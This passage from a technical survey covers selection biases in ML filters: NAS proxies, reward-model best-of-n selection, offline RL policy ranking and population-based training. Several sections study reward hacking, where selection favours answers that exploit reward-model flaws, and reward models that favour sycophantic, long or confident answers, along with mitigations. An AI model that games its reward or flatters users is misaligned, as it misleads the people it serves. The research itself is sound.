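Some fixes limit skip connections directly. P-DARTS randomly switches them off during the search, often at first and less often later, as the survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes. DARTS+ ends the search early, for example once a cell has two skip connections. These fixes require the developer to already know which trait is spreading.

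Other fixes do not target skip connections specifically. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) found that poor designs tend to appear when the validation loss has high curvature with respect to the mixing weights, and proposed stopping the search when this curvature grows. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) keeps the training the same but chooses the final operations by testing how much each contributes to the supernet's performance, rather than by mixing weight. This gave better designs, so at least part of the problem was that a large mixing weight does not mean an operation is useful.

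Newer methods can avoid the collapse into skip connections. *MIDAS* (2026) reports that the original DARTS still filled its cells with them during a 100-epoch search, while a version that calculates the mixing weights separately for each input stayed stable.

### Robustness as an unmeasured trait

A filter that predicts accuracy well may predict other qualities poorly, such as robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make the network misclassify it. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether 15 proxies could predict robustness for the 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201. They fitted one model using all the proxies and another using only the most informative one. The table shows how much of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy each model explained on networks it had not seen. A negative value means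 the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average for every network.

| Images | All 15 proxies | Most informative proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM attack (one step) | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Square attack (no access to gradients) | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| APGD attack (many steps of varying size) | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| PGD attack (many small steps) | 0.65 | −0.31 |

A single proxy was enough to predict ordinary accuracy but not accuracy under the stronger attacks. The gap varied by dataset and was small on ImageNet16-120, where the proxy jacov alone explained 0.61 of the variation in ordinary accuracy and 0.58 of the variation in accuracy under the PGD attack.

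Selecting for ordinary accuracy probably makes the survivors somewhat more robust, because a network that misclassifies the original images will usually do no better on altered ones. But it does little to help the developer choose between two equally accurate networks when one is much easier to fool. The full set of proxies contains useful information about robustness, but Lukasik and colleagues could extract it only by fitting their models to thousands of networks whose robustness had already been measured.

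### How far newer predictors have removed the biases

Predictors have improved since 2022, but a simple parameter count is still hard to beat in some spaces. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 predictors in four spaces. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy for some of these predictors. The networks in the last space differ only in width. AZ-NAS and the study's own CoRA-Rank each combine several proxies, and CoRA-Refine adds brief training.

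| Predictor | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoRA-Rank | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CoRA-Refine | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues say that no single proxy robustly beats the parameter count everywhere. In their own figures, ZiCo beats it in all four search spaces, but by only 0.02 where only the width varies. The combined proxies do much better than the parameter count when the wiring varies, but worse when only the width does. Two other recent proxies, MeCo and Dextr, ranked the width-only networks roughly in reverse, so a developer using them there would have kept the worst networks.

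CoRA-Refine corrects the proxies by training about 6% of the designs for 15% of the usual schedule, which takes about 1% of the compute needed to train them all fully. It extrapolates their learning curves, then fits a model that predicts where the proxies are wrong. In the DARTS space, shuffling the curves between designs removed the improvement, so the improvement came from the training.

The correction improved the overall ranking more reliably than it improved the final choice. In the width-only space on CIFAR-100, one misleading early curve led CoRA-Refine to rank first a network with only 67.60% accuracy, while the proxies alone picked one with 70.12%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend training a shortlist briefly before choosing.

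In another comparison, four methods each picked a network from the same 100,000 designs in the DARTS space, and each pick was trained five times. The random pick had 3.23 million parameters and a test error of 3.09%. AZ-NAS picked a larger network, with 4.26 million parameters, that did no better, at 3.11%. CoRA-Refine's pick was the largest, at 4.56 million, and had the lowest error, at 2.81%. One pick per method is weak evidence, but it suggests that newer predictors can still favour larger networks, sometimes without any gain in accuracy.

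## Filtering with reward models and learned value estimates

Researchers can check a predicted accuracy by fully training the network, but they have no comparable test for whether an answer is helpful, and people are too slow to judge every output. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest. The reward model's errors as a filter depend on what its training data contained.

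### From comparisons to a score

The training data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one a person preferred. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

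An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Wistuba and Pedapati used the same formula to rank training runs.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons between answers, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change how well the model fits the comparisons. If every comparison is between answers to the same question, scores for different questions may not be comparable. A developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score could then end up with answers to only some of the questions.

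Developers use reward model scores as a filter in three ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer keeps the top-rated answers and trains the model to produce more like them. Developers can also compare policies or checkpoints by their average scores. For robots and game-playing programs, they often use a value function instead, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given situation.

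### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Best-of-n makes high-scoring outputs more common and the rest rarer. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the filter has made it, then average. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) discusses the standard formula, which is an upper bound:

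KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be an output's percentile by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without a filter, every u is equally likely. The best of n outputs has density n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm). A selected output is typically about six times as likely as it was before selection. An output with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The bound grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

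The true divergence is lower if the model often gives the same answer. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times the system samples it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return outputs the original model could already produce. This is weak protection against reward model errors when n is large. If one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, a set of 16 outputs contains at least one of these 1.6% of the time, and a set of 1,000 does 63% of the time.

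### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured how answer quality changes as a reward model picks the best of n answers and n grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and the gold model to score it.

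The gold score first rose with n and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the unfiltered model fitted

R = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly it wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the best choice were n = 16, for example, the whole gain would be gone at 7.3 nats, or n of about 4,200. Beyond that, a randomly chosen answer would be better than the selected one.

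Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models did better and declined more slowly. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

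The researchers also trained a model against the same reward models with reinforcement learning. This moved its outputs much further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did. But at the same reward-model score, the two methods had similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. The models were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, so these results may not hold for models that can.

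The decline starts later with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, so returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

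Their theory explains the slow growth in a simplified setting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide the reward model with no information about other answers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, so no filter trained on those comparisons can gain more than that. The theory also implies that a developer can raise n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the question.

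### Reward hacking at inference time

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail at large n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the shortfall of best-of-n from a good policy is at most about

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is larger when the original model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on that model's outputs. More samples make it likelier that the set contains a good answer, but they also make it likelier that it contains a badly overrated one.

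To see where the √n comes from, suppose that true quality runs from 0 to 1, and that the reward model is exact except on one answer in 400, which has quality 0 but receives a score of 1. Then ε is only 0.05. At least one such answer appears 4% of the time with 16 samples and 63% of the time with 400. Huang and colleagues also proved that losses of this size occur in some cases, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the bound.

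In robot control, the decline can begin when the number of candidates, n, is still very small. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) trained a scorer on 500 comparisons and used it to choose among noisy copies of a robot's intended action. On a drawer task, a single noisy action earned an average return of 755, but selecting from 16 or more earned only 530. On a plate-sliding task, selection was already worse than a single action at n = 4. When the scorer was trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single action at every n.

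Accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict which scorers would fail. A scorer that used camera images ranked the pairs about as well as one that used exact positions (0.87 versus 0.88), but a hard search against the image scorer earned 283 on the drawer task, compared with 504 for the other. The held-out pairs cover ordinary actions, so they don't test the scorer on the actions it overrates most, which are the ones a hard search selects.

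A flawed scorer can still improve performance averaged over many tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy in 60 simulated situations, scoring possible actions with a physics simulator to which they had added known errors. Choosing from 75 actions instead of taking the first raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free simulator raised it to 49.8%, so the flawed one achieved about half that gain.

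Results got worse for some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near simulated humans, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's movements, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 actions to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They took a rule that rejects every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe and applied it to the same saved situations with different numbers of actions. The rule picked an unsafe action that had passed the safety check in 95 decisions when it had 5 actions to choose from, and in 161 when it had 75.

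### Hedged and pessimistic selection

The simplest remedy is to make n smaller, but this also reduces the chance of sampling a good answer. Soft best-of-n keeps n large and picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's score. It nearly always picks the top-scoring answer when λ is large and ignores the scores when λ = 0.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a way to tune λ. In a test where the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained reward models, it reached the peak of the curve without the later fall. Tuning requires some true scores, so the developer must obtain better judgements of at least a sample of answers.

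Khattar and colleagues found smaller benefits in their robot experiments. With 75 actions, the best soft setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another. No single setting was best for every type of error.

Huang and colleagues took a more cautious approach. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as before, so the influence of a rare error grows with n. Their method gives each answer the weight

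max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where λ is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1, and β sets the degree of caution. The weights limit how much more likely any output can become, and the limit depends on β instead of n. The method therefore has a guaranteed minimum performance however many answers the system samples. Accuracy can still fall as n grows, but not below that minimum.

The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the unfiltered model, for one language model on school mathematics problems with n = 8,192.

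| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many differences across the study's tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also used the best value of β they found.

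Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. They train this network only on GSM8K, the school mathematics set. When its prediction is badly wrong, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so the system subtracts a penalty from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

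| Test | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty made the decline on GSM8K much smaller. Yu and colleagues' averages there still drop by 1.5 points, although they describe accuracy as rising steadily with n. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores lowered accuracy overall.

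In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from recognising format rather than sound reasoning. Because the penalty favours familiar answers, a filter that uses it will sometimes reject a good answer that is unusual.

### Length, agreement and confident tone

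Many reward models give higher scores to longer responses, and some of that increase is deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that this relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model.

Newer reward models have less length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to several models whose training was already meant to remove this bias. The correction changed the scores of short answers by less than 10%, and those of long answers by up to 20% in one model. It partly reversed an earlier overcorrection, so some of these filters may now penalize long answers too much.

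*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that adding a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Reward models can also favour sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared reward model scores for answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. On a significant share of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average, and the pattern was similar across several reward models.

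Best-of-n can turn a modest bias of this kind into a large one. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the mistake and score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the rest. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the chosen answer agrees with the mistake about 70% of the time with n = 16 and about 84% of the time with n = 1,000.

Length and sycophancy are also related. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), AI judges rated 1,200 answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy. The rank correlation between length and sycophancy was 0.18 overall and 0.55 when the user appealed to authority. It was −0.16 when users sought praise, because the most flattering answers were short. The judges may partly mistake length for flattery, or flattery may take more words. Either way, a developer who used these judges to keep the least sycophantic of 16 answers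 would tend to keep one that was shorter than average, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations overall and nearly 1 when the user appealed to authority.

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes evidence that length bias and sycophancy overlap inside reward models. A detector trained to recognise answers that exploit one bias also recognised answers that exploit the other, and a model trained to exploit only one became worse on both. Measuring length alone could therefore miss a rise in sycophancy.

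Reward models also give higher scores to answers with a confident tone, which encourages models to replace hedged answers with confident ones regardless of the model's actual certainty. This bias comes partly from human raters, who, according to findings cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would share it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment could not detect such a problem, because it treated the gold model's judgements as correct by definition.

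### Filtered outputs as training data

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so a selection error affects only that answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on the selected answers, so the next round starts from a model that produces more of the kind of answer the filter scores highly. Huang and colleagues note that developers widely use best-of-n in this way when training leading models.

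The effect builds up quickly over repeated rounds. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the distribution of its selected answers exactly, and the developer uses the same reward model every time. Choosing the best of n answers from a model that already imitates the best of n is then equivalent to choosing the best of n² from the original model. After k rounds, the result is equivalent to the best of n^k.

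| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of outputs with a top-scoring flaw, if 0.1% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

The developer has sampled only 48 answers per question, but the selection is as strong as choosing from 4,096. In the earlier example, where true quality peaked at n = 16, the third round would cancel almost all the gain. A flaw too rare to notice at first would appear in nearly every output.

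Real training is less exact. The model may fail to learn some of what distinguishes the selected answers, which slows the process. It may also generalise from them and produce answers longer or more confident than any in the training set, something best-of-n alone cannot do. Mixing in unfiltered data or keeping more answers per question weakens each round of selection.

The main remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest model's outputs and retrain the reward model each round. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds cover a total distance d, and each new reward model is as good on the current outputs as the first was on the original ones, the final gold score rises by

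β × d × ln k

compared with a single round. The improvement comes from reducing the errors that appear when outputs move away from the training data. Ordinary noise is unaffected, and so is any bias that the raters themselves keep. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated this without testing it, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

### Ranking policies that have never been run

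In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from recorded data. A developer can train many policies with different settings, but testing every one may be unsafe if they control a robot or choose medical treatments. The developer then has to choose among them without running them, usually by ranking them with a learned value function.

The value function is trained on recorded actions but used to estimate the value of actions the new policy would take. If those actions are rare in the records, there is little evidence to correct a wrong estimate. A policy trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to choose overrated ones, an effect known as the winner's curse. The error also spreads to earlier decisions, because the value of each action is estimated partly from the estimated value of the situation that follows.

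Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in simulation, where they could run every policy to find its real value. For each task, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms and ran each policy 100 times. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. CRR also copies them but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. D4PG chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, even if they are unlike any in the records.

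The value functions overestimated nearly all the policies, D4PG's most and behaviour cloning's least. On the tasks with a simulated human body, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst, so a developer who ranked all 256 policies together by estimated value would have put the failures at the top.

Estimating the values again helped. Paine and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation, which keeps the policy π fixed and trains a new value function Q on the same records. For each recorded step, the new function learns to predict

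r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. The new estimates also contain errors, but the policy did not learn to seek them out. With these estimates, the rank correlation with real value was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR. The best-survivor gap after keeping five policies was low for both and often close to zero.

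D4PG's policies on the human-body tasks remained hard to rank, even with the new estimates. The reliable procedure was to use algorithms that stay close to the recorded actions and then re-estimate the values of the resulting policies. This excludes policies that act very differently from the records, including any that would have performed better.

Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as network size, and the developer cannot run the policies to find out which settings work. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that compares value functions without such settings. The method worked on Atari games, but in tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot arm, the available value functions were poor, so they combined it with a separate evaluation of each policy.

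The problem was still open two years later. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most research on offline learning avoided it by reporting results for the best settings, which researchers can identify only by running the policies. Work on choosing the evaluator continues, for example in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

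A developer who can run the policies must decide how many times to test each one. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* suggests using recorded data to reduce the number of new runs, or ending a test once a checkpoint is unlikely to win. Under one existing rule, a checkpoint's score is its worst run, so testing can stop as soon as a single run falls below the current leader's worst. This saves a lot of testing, but it favours consistent policies and can reject a policy with a better average because of a single bad run.

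## Population-based training and the preference for quick gains

Population-based training replaces each weak run with an altered copy of a strong one, so the number of runs stays the same, whereas Successive Halving has fewer runs after every cut. The early score then determines both which networks continue and what later networks start from, so a mistaken preference can spread through the whole population.

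### How the copying works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method. In a typical version:

1. Many learners train in parallel, each with its own random starting weights and settings.
2. At regular intervals, the system ranks them by current performance.
3. Each learner in the bottom fifth takes on the weights and settings of a random learner from the top fifth.
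4. The system multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

The whole process takes about as long as one training run, given enough machines. The best network at the end has usually trained under a series of settings, some inherited from the networks it descends from.

A small example in the original paper shows why copying helps. Two numbers start at 0.9, and bringing both down to zero earns a score of 1.2. One learner's training reduces only the first number, and the other's reduces only the second. Alone, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its direction, they build on each other's progress and reach 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

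The method also worked on real tasks. It reached an average of 106% of human performance on 15 three-dimensional game levels, compared with 93% for the same number of learners with random fixed settings. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181%. In machine translation, the method slightly outperformed a schedule that people had spent a long time tuning.

### One surviving ancestor

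Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments and found that, in each, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. They attributed this partly to the copying rule. Each copy has one parent, so the number of original family lines can fall but never rise. Still, several large families survived for a long time before one took over.

A common ancestor is weak evidence that this agent had the best start, because family lines would die out even if the scores were pure chance. With 45 learners and a fifth of them replaced each round, random copying would leave a single line after roughly 150 rounds on average. One of the two experiments, which trained image generators, had that many learners and ran for 200 rounds. Real differences in quality make one line take over faster.

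Small populations have less variety to lose. The table gives the final Atari scores of the best learner, averaged over three repeats.

| Game | 10 learners, no copying | 10 learners, copying | 80 learners, no copying | 80 learners, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 | 1,511 | 2,055 | 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 | 4,110 | 4,279 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 | 5,509 | 6,506 | 9,001 |
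| Enduro | 1,838 | 1,958 | 2,166 | 2,292 |

With 10 learners, copying helped on two games and hurt on two, but with 20 or more it helped on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 40 learners, because a smaller population can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

An agent can also be copied because it was lucky, which is sometimes useful. It may stumble on a good strategy while exploring a game, and its copies then have that strategy in their weights. But these agents' scores were averages over only their last 10 games, so an agent could also be copied after a lucky run from which it learned nothing.

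### Why the population lowers its learning rate too soon

Population-based training shares the short-horizon bias towards low learning rates and can act on it at every comparison.

A simplified example with two learners shows how. Suppose the loss is the remaining error, which starts at 100, plus temporary noise. At a learning rate of r, each stage of training removes 4r of the remaining error, while the noise adds 10r to the loss for as long as the rate stays at r. Learner A starts with a rate of 4 and learner B with a rate of 1. The system compares them after each of the first two stages.

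| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in stage 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss at first comparison | 84 + 40 = 124 | 96 + 10 = 106 |
| Result | copies B, rate halved | continues |
| Rate in stage 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss at second comparison | 94 + 5 = 99 | 92 + 10 = 102 |
| Result | continues | copies A |

The first comparison erases A's larger reduction in remaining error, which the noise had hidden. The second favours an even lower rate. A would have lost again even if the system had doubled the copied rate to 2 instead, with a loss of 108.

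If both learners then keep a rate of 0.5 for three more stages, each finishes with a loss of 93. If A had kept its original rate for four stages and dropped to 0.5 for the fifth, it would have finished with a loss of 39. By the second comparison, neither learner has A's original weights or high rate, so the population would have to find both again.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, observed this preference for quick gains on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They trained 50 networks and compared them about every two passes through the data. Population-based training lowered the learning rate from the start, whereas good hand-tuned schedules keep it high for much of the training. The best schedule it found reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

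These figures come from training a new network from scratch on each schedule, so the low accuracy is due to the schedule itself, not to a lucky validation score or a problem with the copied weights.

### FIRE PBT rewards improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the learners into groups with different goals. One group competes on current accuracy, as before. Each of the other groups is a parent to the next, and its members compete on how useful their weights would be to that group.

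Extra learners called evaluators measure progress that a learner's current loss doesn't show. An evaluator copies the weights of a learner in the parent group and the settings of the best learner in the next group, then trains and records its accuracy. In the two-learner example, an evaluator could take A's weights after stage 1 and train them at B's rate of 1. After one stage, its loss would be 80 + 10 = 90, compared with 102 for B, so A's progress would become visible.

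To compare two evaluators, the system finds the point where the curve that starts lower reaches the other's starting accuracy, then checks which evaluator reaches the higher accuracy within the same number of further steps. Suppose one evaluator starts at 60% and reaches 68% after 500 steps, while another starts at 50%, climbs to 60%, and reaches 66% after 500 more. The first ranks higher, although the second has gained more in total. Early gains are often easier, so comparing total gains would favour networks that started with low accuracy.

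If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the learner whose settings it copied, that learner copies the evaluator's weights. This moves networks trained at a high learning rate into a group with a lower one, and their training history forms a complete schedule.

The table gives ImageNet results, averaged over five experiments per method. The last column is the test accuracy after replaying the best schedule from scratch.

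| Method | Learners, including evaluators | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary population-based training | 50 | 75.8% | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT, two groups | 22 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT, three groups | 36 | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT, four groups | 50 | 80.6% | 76.5% |

FIRE PBT recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, even with fewer than half the learners. But it only matched the hand-tuned schedule, so it is mainly useful for problems where nobody knows a good schedule yet. On two simulated robots, with three experiments per method, it learned faster and reached better final performance than both ordinary population-based training and random search.

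The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish better. The settings must be similar because otherwise a drop in the learning rate would look like fast improvement. The assumption can still fail if a network improves quickly and then levels off.

### Multiple-Frequencies PBT compares at several intervals

A simpler remedy is to wait longer between comparisons. If the first comparison in the example came after three stages, A would have a loss of 52 + 40 = 92 and B a loss of 88 + 10 = 98, so A would be kept. But waiting longer wastes more computation on bad learners, and the best interval depends on the task.

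Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, use several intervals at once. They split 32 agents into four groups of eight, which compare their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps. Within each group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter. The third quarter is open to better agents from other groups, under a rule that depends on where they come from:

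- If the better agent is from a group with a longer interval, the copy takes both its weights and its settings. An agent that wins despite less frequent selection suggests that the faster group has been too greedy.
- If it is from a group with a shorter interval, the copy takes only the weights. Its settings come from the best agent in its own group, which keeps prematurely low learning rates from spreading.

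Doulazmi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives the best agent's score after 50 million and 1 billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven repeats. Random search uses 32 agents whose settings are chosen at random and then stay fixed, with no copying between agents.

| Task | Random search, 50M | Ordinary PBT, 50M | Multiple intervals, 50M | Random search, 1B | Ordinary PBT, 1B | Multiple intervals, 1B |
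|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The danger of favoring quick gains is clearest on Walker2D. Ordinary population-based training (PBT), with comparisons every million steps, led random search at 50 million steps but hardly improved over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. A developer who evaluated the two methods only at 50 million steps would have chosen the worse one for a long run. By a billion steps, ordinary PBT was behind random search on every task except Hopper, where the two were almost level.

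Learning rates are only part of the problem. In another experiment, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed settings, including the learning rate, and allowed only the weights to be copied. Ordinary PBT beat independent agents on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where spreading lucky discoveries helped. On other tasks it could fall behind them, because frequent copying had filled the population with similar agents stuck on the same mediocre solution. On Humanoid, one such solution is to run on one leg, and an agent has to get much worse before it can learn a better way to run.

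Adding agents didn't reliably fix this. On Humanoid, ordinary PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, probably because a larger population sooner finds a mediocre solution that offers quick gains. A longer interval did help, but the best length depended on the task, at 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. The combined method matched or beat all four single intervals, each tested with the full 32 agents. Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare it with FIRE PBT, which has no public code and would have taken substantial resources to reproduce.

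A preference for quick gains, or greediness, is not always harmful. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five versions of population-based training and found that none was best both when quick gains lead to good final results and when they don't. Versions that use a statistical model to choose new settings tended to be greedier than those that change settings at random. The paper also corrects an earlier theoretical claim about the model-based versions, whose results approach those of the greediest schedule over time, not those of the best one.

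Splitting a population into four groups is impractical if the developer can train only eight learners. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, instead lengthen the interval between comparisons over time. In one example, learners in a single population are compared after every 1% of the training budget, then every 2%, then every 4%, moving to the next interval when progress stalls. At each move, half the learners restart from random weights. The rest keep shrunken weights with added noise, which preserves some of their learning but gives them a chance to leave a poor solution. With a budget of eight full training runs, the method on average matched or beat five earlier versions of population-based training across eight tasks.

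### Population-based training of language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to the reinforcement-learning stage of language models, where a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs on four benchmarks: logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following (Nemotron), and two sets of digital-assistant tasks (Gaia2 and AppWorld). Each method had 2,880 GPU-hours on Gaia2 and 2,112 on each of the others.

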